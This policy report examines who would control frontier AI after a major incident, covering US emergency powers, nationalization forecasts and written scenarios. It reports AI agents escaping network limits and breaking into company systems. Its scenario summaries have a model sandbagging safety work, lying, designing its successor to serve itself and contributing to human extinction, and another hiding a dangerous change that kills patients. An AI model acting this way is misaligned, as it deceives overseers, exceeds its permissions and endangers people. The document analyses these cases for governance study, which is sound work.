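# Who Would Take Control of Frontier AI After a Major AI Incident

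## Incidents, institutions and what control of frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. As of December 2026, private companies still make most decisions about it. The leaders in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which choose what to train and keep the finished models. Since June, however, the Trump administration has had a strong and only partly public say in when the most capable models reach customers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also build frontier models, and their government has its own ways of steering them.

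A major AI incident could change this arrangement. The term covers any event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm serious enough to make a national government respond. Afterwards, a president's office, the armed forces or intelligence agencies, or one favoured company might make the main decisions, or those decisions might be divided among more bodies than before. Forecasts of who would take control are hard to compare, partly because forecasters mean different things by "control".

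### Control as six decisions

Control of frontier AI is the power to make the main decisions about it, which does not require owning anything. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizing a company as the most extreme of many possible measures. It focuses on narrower questions of who keeps the models, who may release them, who may use them, and who has the final say. Control consists mostly of six decisions.

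The earliest decision is whether to train a model at all. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. American companies decide for themselves whether to train one. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing a model.

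Control over release is more contested. The same order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, determines which models count. Formally, the company still picks the launch date. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, disputes that this is true in practice, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

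Their best evidence for a standing system is one launch. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. A single case is weak evidence, and OpenAI did agree to the request, although it had good reason to after seeing a rival lose its products. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

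Access concerns who may use a model and for what. Anthropic restricted access on its own initiative in the spring by offering its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Earlier in the year, it had fallen out with the Department of War over two uses it would not support, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review essay interprets that dispute as one over who sets the limits, since both sides agreed that the state should have the technology.

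Custody of the weights matters because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. If a company publishes the weights, which makes the model open-weight, it gives up custody permanently because no later order can retrieve the copies.

Computing power is a separate means of controlling frontier AI, often held by different organizations. A few large cloud companies rent out much of the hardware for training and running frontier models, and the Cairo Review suggests that they may become regulators of a sort. A government could also exert control this way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state that monopolized the necessary computers could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalizing any company.

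The last form of control is the power to halt a system, during training or after deployment. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties now hold the ability to build systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions about them. Outside evaluators can examine them and give warnings, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

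Authority to stop an AI system is also of little use to people who don't know what the system is doing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal tests and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests throughout, but its engineers, who saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

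Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly: a person or institution has it only if it can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, and is held accountable if it fails to do so. By that standard, it is doubtful that anyone controls frontier AI today. Forecasting who would take control requires a looser definition, the right to decide, because an institution can win that right long before it is able to decide well.

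An invented case shows how different parties can make the six decisions. A company called Northgate runs its models in data centres owned by a cloud company, Brightwater. A criminal gang uses Northgate's best model to shut down a city's water supply, and the government steps in.

| Decision | Who holds it before the attack | Who holds it after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | Northgate's board | Northgate's board |
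| Whether to release | Northgate, after informal talks with officials | The commerce department |
| Who gets access | Northgate | An intelligence agency, which vets each customer |
| Who keeps the weights | Northgate | Northgate |
| Who allocates computing power | Brightwater | Brightwater |
| Who may halt a system | Northgate's chief executive | The chief executive or the commerce secretary |

Northgate still decides what to build and has the weights, while a civilian department and an intelligence agency have each gained something different. Newspapers would probably report this as a government takeover. A useful forecast therefore specifies which decision it is about. If it must name a single body as in control, the best test is whose view prevails when the three disagree.

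### Five outcomes

The forecasts and historical comparisons point to five broad outcomes.

- Executive control: a president or other head of government holds the main decisions, through the central office or through civilian departments. A commerce department that approves every release would be an example.
- Military or intelligence control: the armed forces, a defence ministry or the intelligence agencies hold them. An American president commands these bodies too, so what separates this outcome from executive control is which staff do the deciding, how secretly, and for what purpose.
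- A national champion: the government favours or designates one company, or one consortium, to build frontier AI for the country. Rivals may survive, but without the contracts, chips or security clearances they would need to keep up.
- Continued private control under new rules: several companies go on making the decisions and take on more duties to report, test or submit to audit.
- Dispersed control: more independent bodies share the main decisions after the incident than before it.

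American policy at the end of 2026 has much in common with the fourth outcome. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that six companies had promised to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They add detail to a September accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". California, New York and Illinois also have binding frontier AI statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

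New rules and dispersal can be hard to tell apart, but the six decisions help to distinguish them. If an auditor can only write a report, the company remains in charge. An auditor who can also block a release holds one of the decisions, so control is more dispersed. Dispersal can also be unintended. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American restrictions may push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off.

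These outcomes can combine, as when an intelligence agency supervises one chosen company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a public-private partnership as an option for the US government, alongside nationalizing developers or starting its own project. Current arrangements are already mixed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies, so an intelligence official runs a presidential initiative that leaves daily decisions to the companies. Analysts also distinguish soft nationalization (growing government control without ownership) from hard nationalization (government ownership or direct management). These terms describe how much control a state takes, and either could accompany several of the five outcomes.

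### Types of incident

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Center for American Progress, sorts the risks of frontier systems into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job losses. Systemic risks play little part in these forecasts because they build up slowly, without a single moment that requires a government response. The other two categories correspond roughly to the two types of incident that forecasters discuss most, misuse attacks and misalignment accidents. In a misuse attack, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by having a model help them build a biological weapon. In a misalignment accident, an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of its developers and users. The OpenAI break-ins of summer 2026 were a misalignment accident with limited damage. The report's "malfunctions" category is broader than misalignment, since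 systems can also fail through plain error.

An attack by a rival state is technically misuse too, but it deserves separate treatment because the attacker is a government, so diplomats and armed forces would have to respond as well as the police. Theft of model weights is also a distinct case because it may not hurt anyone at the time, but the thief can run the model from then on without the developer's safeguards.

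The mildest type is the near miss or leaked warning, in which somebody stops the harm in time, or an insider or a document reveals a danger that has not yet done any damage. Such events can still lead to government action. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, though no disaster had prompted the disclosure. The announcement led to the executive order of June 2026, which gave the NSA's director a formal role in deciding which models merit government attention.

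Any of these events can be a warning shot, meaning an incident that clearly shows a danger without being an irreversible catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations called the OpenAI episode an early warning of one route to losing control of AI. A single incident can also fit several types. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights and pass them to a criminal gang, whose copy of the model then does more damage than the gang intended. Officials would have to classify the incident within hours, probably before they knew half the facts.

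### Factors that may decide the outcome

Seven features of an incident and its setting could plausibly push control one way or another. The directions below are hypotheses to test.

- Incident type may determine which agency looks competent. A foreign attack suits the military. A model that escapes its developer's restraints suits nobody obvious.
- Attribution is the finding, official or public, of who or what caused the incident. It can come late or be wrong, and governments may act on it anyway.
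- The number of deaths should raise the pressure to act, though the Mythos case shows that Washington will move with no deaths at all.
- Speed favours whoever can already give orders. A crisis that unfolds over days leaves little room for a legislature.
- Fault may cost its owner power. If the developer was careless, officials have a reason to take decisions away from it. If a government agency was running the system, the same logic favours courts, legislators and outside inspectors.
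- Existing legal powers limit what a government can do quickly.
- The number of companies at the frontier affects how easily a state could pick one. With a single clear leader the choice makes itself, whereas three close rivals would all lobby against losing.

The sources disagree most about legal powers. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing in June without statutory authority. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), argues that current laws appear adequate for a government that takes the technology seriously. Its author claims no legal expertise and relies on chatbot summaries, so the essay is better evidence of what AI safety writers expect than of what courts would allow.

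### Predicting who will take control and arguing about who should

Much writing on this subject is about who should control frontier AI, not who would take control after a major incident. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a debate on whether people should prefer elected governments or private companies to have more power over advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate projects, national projects and a US-led project of allied countries against seven desirable properties, and finds that the allied project raises fewer concerns about legitimacy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from an international project that has a monopoly on building AGI and makes it harder for the leading country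 to slide into dictatorship. Even if both papers are right, either project could still be very unlikely in the month after an attack.

Some sources separate the question of what governments will do from what they should do. *Soft Nationalization*, which sets out thirteen groups of measures that Washington might use, says it is modelling likely American behaviour, not advocating any policy. The online essay on government control of AGI predicts that states will seek that control, but leaves open whether they will get it in time and whether that would be good. Other sources address both questions together. The Center for American Progress argues that the president has taken control of releases and that Congress should rein this in. The first claim is based on export controls and company statements that anyone can check, and its truth does not depend on whether the second is right.

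The question of who will control frontier AI is not fully separate from who should, because arguments about who should have control can change who gets it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to comparing AI chips to atomic bombs, and the Cairo Review interprets his objection as a warning that such comparisons may bring about the state control they seem to call for. The number of officials who believe an argument therefore matters to a forecaster, whether or not the argument is sound.

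## What US law allows and the forms of control analysts expect

After a major AI incident, American officials would have to start with existing powers, since Congress seldom passes a law within days. Four sets of powers matter most for frontier AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before technology reaches foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers it considers security risks.

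| Power | Who signs | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA order | The president, or a department head acting for the president | A finding that the order serves national defence | Days |
| Export control letter | The commerce secretary or the department's export bureau | A judgement that particular exports pose a security risk | Hours |
| IEEPA order | The president, after which the Treasury or Commerce writes the rules | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Days |
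| Supply-chain risk designation | The defence secretary | A finding of risk to the department's own systems | Days to sign, months to carry out |

None of these is a general power to take over an American company. The original DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Hard nationalization would therefore probably need a new law or owners willing to sell.

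### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of these powers. A priority order makes a company serve the government before its other customers, and agencies routinely issue such orders, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

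Few lawyers would dispute that, after a large cyberattack, a priority order could put government defenders ahead of every other customer for a model. A demand that the company drop its own limits on use would be harder to justify. Officials would argue that they wanted the same model on different terms, and the company would answer that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. An order to retrain a model without its safeguards has weaker legal support, because it looks like a demand for a new product and may infringe the company's freedom of speech. The government can obtain information much more easily. The Biden administration used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on training and safety tests, under an order that Trump later rescinded.

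Using the Defense Production Act (DPA) depends mostly on the president's judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), to use Title I, a president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power fits that description better than a model does, because a company with enough computers can serve one model to many customers at once. Presidents do not seem to find the Act's conditions hard to meet. Trump invoked the Act for munitions in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*) and for oil in October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

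Refusing a formal order can bring criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. The government may not need to issue an order, because a credible threat can change a company's behaviour.

Congress has a slower check, since most of the Act expires unless members renew it. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), part of a stopgap law that Trump signed in September, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president would have fewer tools if an incident happened during a lapse. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under existing contracts.

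A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The text published in March (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit a president's control of the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would restrain a president less after a major AI incident than before one, because the incident would be a reason to declare an emergency.

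The Defense Production Act favours the White House. It also favours the Pentagon when the president delegates the power to it or when military need is the reason for the order. In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

### Export control letters

Export law gives the Commerce Department the fastest of the four powers. The department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for named exports as soon as it arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says these letters are used fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, usually because of links to weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 Commerce used one against AI models for the first time, applying it to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

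A letter can make a company stop supplying something, but it cannot make the company hand over a model, build a new one or serve the government first. How much a letter can stop depends on what counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself. A model's answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to build controlled items such as cyberweapons. Ordinary use over the internet, which is how most customers use the models, is the doubtful case.

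Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating use of an AI model as an export. Users never see the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce would likely answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another system on its replies. But the same rules exempt compiled software from the ban on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay's reading of the current rules seems stronger. The House apparently saw a gap too, since it passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export control.

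In an emergency, the Commerce Department may be able to impose controls even if its legal argument is weak. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agency actions, so a company must usually argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Members of Congress can demand an explanation, but they would need to pass a law to overturn a letter that Commerce refused to withdraw. In the first days after an incident, this power favours the commerce secretary and, through the secretary, the president.

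### Emergency economic powers and supply-chain designations

IEEPA suits an attack from abroad. Once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, the government can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. For example, it could stop an American cloud company from renting computers to a foreign group that had stolen model weights. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services.

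IEEPA is poorly suited to a domestic accident. It does not let the government force an American company to work for it, and it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its output, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The Supreme Court also struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, which shows that it will enforce limits on emergency powers. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, though the president can veto it. IEEPA favours the White House and the Treasury, mainly when officials have already blamed a foreigner.

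A supply-chain risk designation is narrower still. It keeps a company's products out of military systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but civilian customers can still buy them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long the process takes. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Hegseth demanded new contract terms on 24 February 2026 and made a formal finding of risk on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

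The courts took much longer and disagreed. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That court had refused in April to pause it, even though the judges thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In a crisis, nearly seven months is long enough for a temporary arrangement to become normal.

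This power strengthens the defence secretary only as a buyer. The secretary can use it to punish a company that refuses the military's terms, but doing so also takes the company's models away from the military. Rozenshtein pointed out that it was an odd match for the DPA threat, which presumed that the Pentagon could not do without Anthropic's technology.

The four powers together suggest executive control in the first days. The commerce secretary can stop a model fastest, and the president has the broadest authority to direct one. None of these laws gives the armed forces or intelligence agencies custody of a company's weights, so they would have to rely on expertise, existing contracts and influence with the president. However, the official who signs an order is not always the one who decides. The Cairo Review essay describes the June 2026 decision on Fable 5 as one that the White House,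 intelligence agencies, AI companies and cloud providers improvised together.

### Soft nationalization as a forecast

Cheng and Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government will want control over particular uses and risks of frontier AI, because private American companies lead the field and advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, which Washington treats as a vital interest. In their view, the government can get that control through oversight, security rules, customer restrictions and contracts, and would turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the same year that Washington would gather frontier AI into a new Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke considered this possible but not the most likely outcome.

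They gave two further reasons for doubting a takeover. Officials believe that private competition produced the American lead and would fear losing it. The companies are enormous, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business, so any seizure would start a legal and political fight. The measures they listed range from real-time monitoring and resident inspectors to government-appointed directors, advance approval of large training runs, and an agency that is the only distributor of advanced AI.

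Two years later, Cheng and Katzke's forecast has proved fairly accurate. The government has gained early access to models, blocked foreign customers and used its buying power against a company that refused its terms, all without taking ownership. Their list of measures included a ban on foreign users. They were less accurate in expecting Washington to avoid steps that held back American AI development, since the June order cut off American as well as foreign customers from two leading American models.

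The forecast's success is also less impressive than it looks, because it was broad enough to include both reporting rules and government-run distribution. Almost any intervention short of seizure would have counted as correct. The most important part of the forecast has also not really been tested. Cheng and Katzke wrote about governments that become more worried over several years, but an attack that killed thousands could change in a week what officials regard as a last resort. Officials might then give little weight to objections about share prices and innovation.

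### The staged path to seizure

The Cairo Review essay divides the same broad expectation into stages. The first is visibility, in which developers must report incidents, disclose large computing clusters and let officials evaluate models. The second is conditional permission, in which the state gains a say over risky deployments, vets users and restricts the release of weights. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development work, secure facilities and government direction over some of a company's computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if the government finds these measures inadequate or a crisis intervenes.

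Four triggers could push Washington to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in hacking or biological engineering, especially if its own developer admits that general release is unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn too late about a training run or a jump in ability, or cannot check it independently.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access and the right to overrule the company.
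- A rival shocks Washington, perhaps through a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that its armed forces have put frontier models to threatening use.

None of the four is simply an attack or an accident. On this path, pressure builds without a disaster, though in the essay a crisis could cut the path short. The list still suggests how different incidents might work. A misalignment accident that a company had hidden would be a severe loss of visibility. A rival obtaining stolen weights would be a geopolitical shock. A misuse attack would publicly show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

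Events in 2026 did not follow the order of the stages. The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two models before Congress had required any developer to report on training or submit to federal tests. The essay partly anticipates this, since it predicts that control will grow more through improvised responses than through legislation. If that is right, the stages are better understood as options than as a sequence, and officials in a hurry may choose whichever measure needs the fewest approvals.

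The essay predicts that frontier AI will most likely end up resembling the American defence industry, with private owners, public dependence, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Outright government ownership would quickly raise difficult questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution. The defence-industry prediction sounds plausible, but it leaves open who would be in charge, since a Pentagon contract and a Commerce Department licence would strengthen different offices.

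### One project without nationalization

A government could also end up with a single national project while every AI company stayed in private hands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines a route in which the president would use the DPA to make companies accept contracts for a government-led project, then use the allocation power to direct computing capacity to it. Once the project held most of the advanced chips, the government would decide whether to train frontier models.

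The plan relies heavily on the least tested part of the DPA. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the Act, read literally, appears to allow it, but experts dispute whether a president could do it in practice without Congress or the courts. A court might accept emergency allocation for a few months but reject a permanent monopoly. If H.R. 7688 became law and courts applied its one-year limit to computing capacity, a long project would be even harder.

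A president might be able to start such a project alone, but some of its safeguards would need legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. A project started in an emergency would probably begin without such a board, leaving the main decisions to the president's appointees.

It is also unclear how separate companies would become one project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which regards a US national project as dangerous, lists this question among its unanswered research questions. The companies have different software, chips and research methods, so putting their staff under one contract would not by itself produce a working team. The quickest way to combine them would probably be to build on whichever company was furthest ahead, which is close to choosing a national champion.

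### How a national champion would emerge

American law has no procedure for naming a national champion in AI. The government would create one through a collection of favours, which it could grant one at a time without announcing anything.

Control usually starts with contracts. A company that wins the main defence and intelligence work gets money, staff with security clearances and an early view of what officials want. Rozenshtein reported that, as of February 2026, several leading companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but only Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. That gave xAI an opening, though leading in contracts is far from controlling the field.

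Computing power would matter more, because if officials reserved scarce chips, electricity or data centres for one company, its rivals would fall behind however good their researchers were. The state could widen the gap by giving that company exclusive access to classified data or secure sites, and by using supply-chain designations to keep competitors out of military work.

A consortium would need relief from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing on prices or dividing up work. The DPA offers some by letting the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on these agreements among the few parts of the Act that never expire, so an administration could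 use it even if most of the Act had lapsed.

Public equity stakes would give the government a financial interest in the champion's success and perhaps a vote. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies.

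However, a government can own part of a company without favouring it. Equal stakes in every leading company would give the government no reason to prefer one, and might discourage it from harming any of them. A stake in a single company is a much stronger sign that the government has chosen a champion, particularly if it also provides computing power. The R Street essay opposes both, arguing that officials would replace the market in choosing winning companies and technologies. Governments have often chosen winners despite this objection.

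A large and lasting technical lead would do most to produce a champion, because officials in a crisis want the best available system and have little time to compare bids. A champion would also be more likely if only one company already had cleared staff and models running on classified networks. Cooperation between the state and the leading company is easier to justify after an outside attack than after an accident the company caused.

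Close competition discourages the government from choosing one company exclusively. When three companies are months apart, the best model in March may be the third best by September, so the government risks tying itself to the wrong one. The losers would also sue and offer better terms. Officials also have more leverage over companies they can replace, as the Pentagon showed when it dropped Anthropic while others were ready to supply it. A consortium would avoid the choice, but rivals would have to share their most valuable secrets.

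An incident could still decide which company the government favours by disqualifying one of them. If the leading company's model caused a deadly accident, officials might turn to the second company, more for its clean record than its talent. They might equally conclude that no company deserved such trust. Because the companies are so closely matched, the government seems more likely to have several favoured suppliers competing for its work than one lasting champion.

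### Whether staff would leave

A common objection to seizure is that the state could take an AI company's offices, computers and weights but lose its researchers, who are its most valuable part and can resign. The Cairo Review essay warns that a nationalized laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. It makes this point about China, but the argument applies at least as well to American researchers, who can easily find other work.

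American law gives the objection some support. The DPA's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so an order would bind the company but not its engineers. State control might also drive out people who wanted to stay. Rozenshtein notes that strict export controls on weights would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including those best able to fix the problem that worried the government. A military project that required security clearances would probably exclude many of the same people.

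Researchers' threat to leave may carry less weight as AI does more of the research itself. The Cairo Review essay mentions a June 2026 paper from Anthropic on models that are getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If models can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a government that holds the weights and enough computers needs far fewer of the original staff. The monopoly on computing power that creates a national project would also weaken the threat, since researchers who resigned would have nowhere else in the country to train a frontier model.

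How many staff the government would need after a seizure depends on what it wants to do. Halting a system or guarding its weights takes a small team, and using an existing model to find software flaws takes only a somewhat larger one, so mass resignations would hardly prevent a seizure for those purposes. Training the next model is more demanding, because people still have to choose the goals, notice when results are misleading and decide whether a system is safe. Automation reduces the number of people needed for that work, but it also makes the few who can judge the results harder to replace.

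The strength of experts' threat to resign also depends on the type of incident. After a misuse attack, officials might reasonably let the model continue the research, since it had done what its users asked. After a misalignment accident, they would be replacing departed experts with the kind of system that had just caused the emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends tighter oversight as models take over more of the research, and that oversight needs skilled people. Experts therefore have more leverage when the government needs to find out why a model went wrong than when it wants to use one against an outside enemy.

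## Written scenarios and who ends up in charge in each

The law limits what officials can do after an incident, but it does not determine what they would choose. Written scenarios explore those choices by following an invented crisis step by step. The most detailed is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research until, by late 2027, the models far outperform the best human AI researchers. Other companies, including a Chinese one called DeepCent, trail by three to nine months.

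### A leak puts a committee in charge

The US government has strong control over OpenBrain before anything goes publicly wrong. In February 2027, officials see a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. An aide drafts a memo of options for the president, the most drastic of which is full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry oppose a takeover, and the president follows their advice, adding only security terms to the company's Pentagon contract. China then steals the model's weights. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and in May the contract begins to require clearances for everyone who works on the models.

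In August, officials prepare a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The officials intend to use the plan only if America's lead is in danger.

A leak is the incident that changes the formal arrangements. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that its newest model, Agent-4, gets better at some safety work when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The researchers describe this suggestive but inconclusive evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower passes to the New York Times in October.

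The public blames the company and its model, while European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI. Congress issues subpoenas, but the White House gains power. It expands OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which several officials join the company's leaders in managing the company. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. Backing down is one of the less convincing steps in the scenario, because by then most employees can no longer contribute usefully to the research.

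Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that neither Congress nor the courts stop OpenBrain because they think both would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. That assumption largely determines who gains control. If a court could suspend the contract within days, or if Congress had its own inspectors in the company, the same leak might lead to a different outcome.

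### Two endings from the same incident

The committee then decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice. The president and the committee keep their posts, but by mid-2028 they approve almost everything the AI recommends. In 2030, a later system that America and China adopt together as part of a peace deal kills nearly everyone.

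In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. The delay erases OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, so the president turns to the August plan. The leaders of the rival American companies accept a form of soft nationalization in return for a place in the project. The president then uses the DPA to close the five leading rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

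The result is a national champion managed jointly by technology executives and government officials. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and they can all read one another's exchanges with the AI. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters seem satisfied. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the committee would eventually have to either hand its power to democratic institutions or use it against them, and they consider both plausible.

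Both endings contain the same leak and the same committee, and two changed votes on the committee would turn one ending into the other. The incident therefore puts the committee in charge without determining what it decides. The endings also deserve different weight as forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. Their prediction of a joint committee is therefore firmer than their prediction that the American projects would merge.

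### Three close rivals instead of one leader

A follow-up scenario from early 2026 drops the assumption that one company dominates the American race. Kokotajlo helped choose its events. In this version, OpenBrain has two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind.

In the first public incident, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that controls its medication dispensers. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the program faster. Weeks later, the system gives extra doses at busy times, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's records show that the model had identified the danger and did not tell the engineers, which makes this a misalignment accident rather than an ordinary bug.

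The public is already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph voluntarily takes the model off the market. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversight posts at each company, and Congress requires the companies to give the Energy Department their models' weights for national security tests. Congress also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The companies still decide what to train and release, so control stays private, under new rules. This is the most believable response in any of these scenarios, because governments often react to a fatal accident by adding inspectors, reporting duties and funding.

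A second incident moves control much further. In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's Agent-4 may be misaligned. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Agent-4 and the Elaris model to test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. Government experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, so the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November, after American intelligence agencies learn that China has moved ahead, the president uses the DPA to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. A new committee of officials and company leaders takes over decisions that matter for national security.

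In the original story, the company at fault absorbs its rivals because only it can keep America ahead. In the follow-up, it loses its computers to a rival because the government has a good alternative. The contrast supports the idea that an accident can disqualify a potential national champion, provided another company is close behind.

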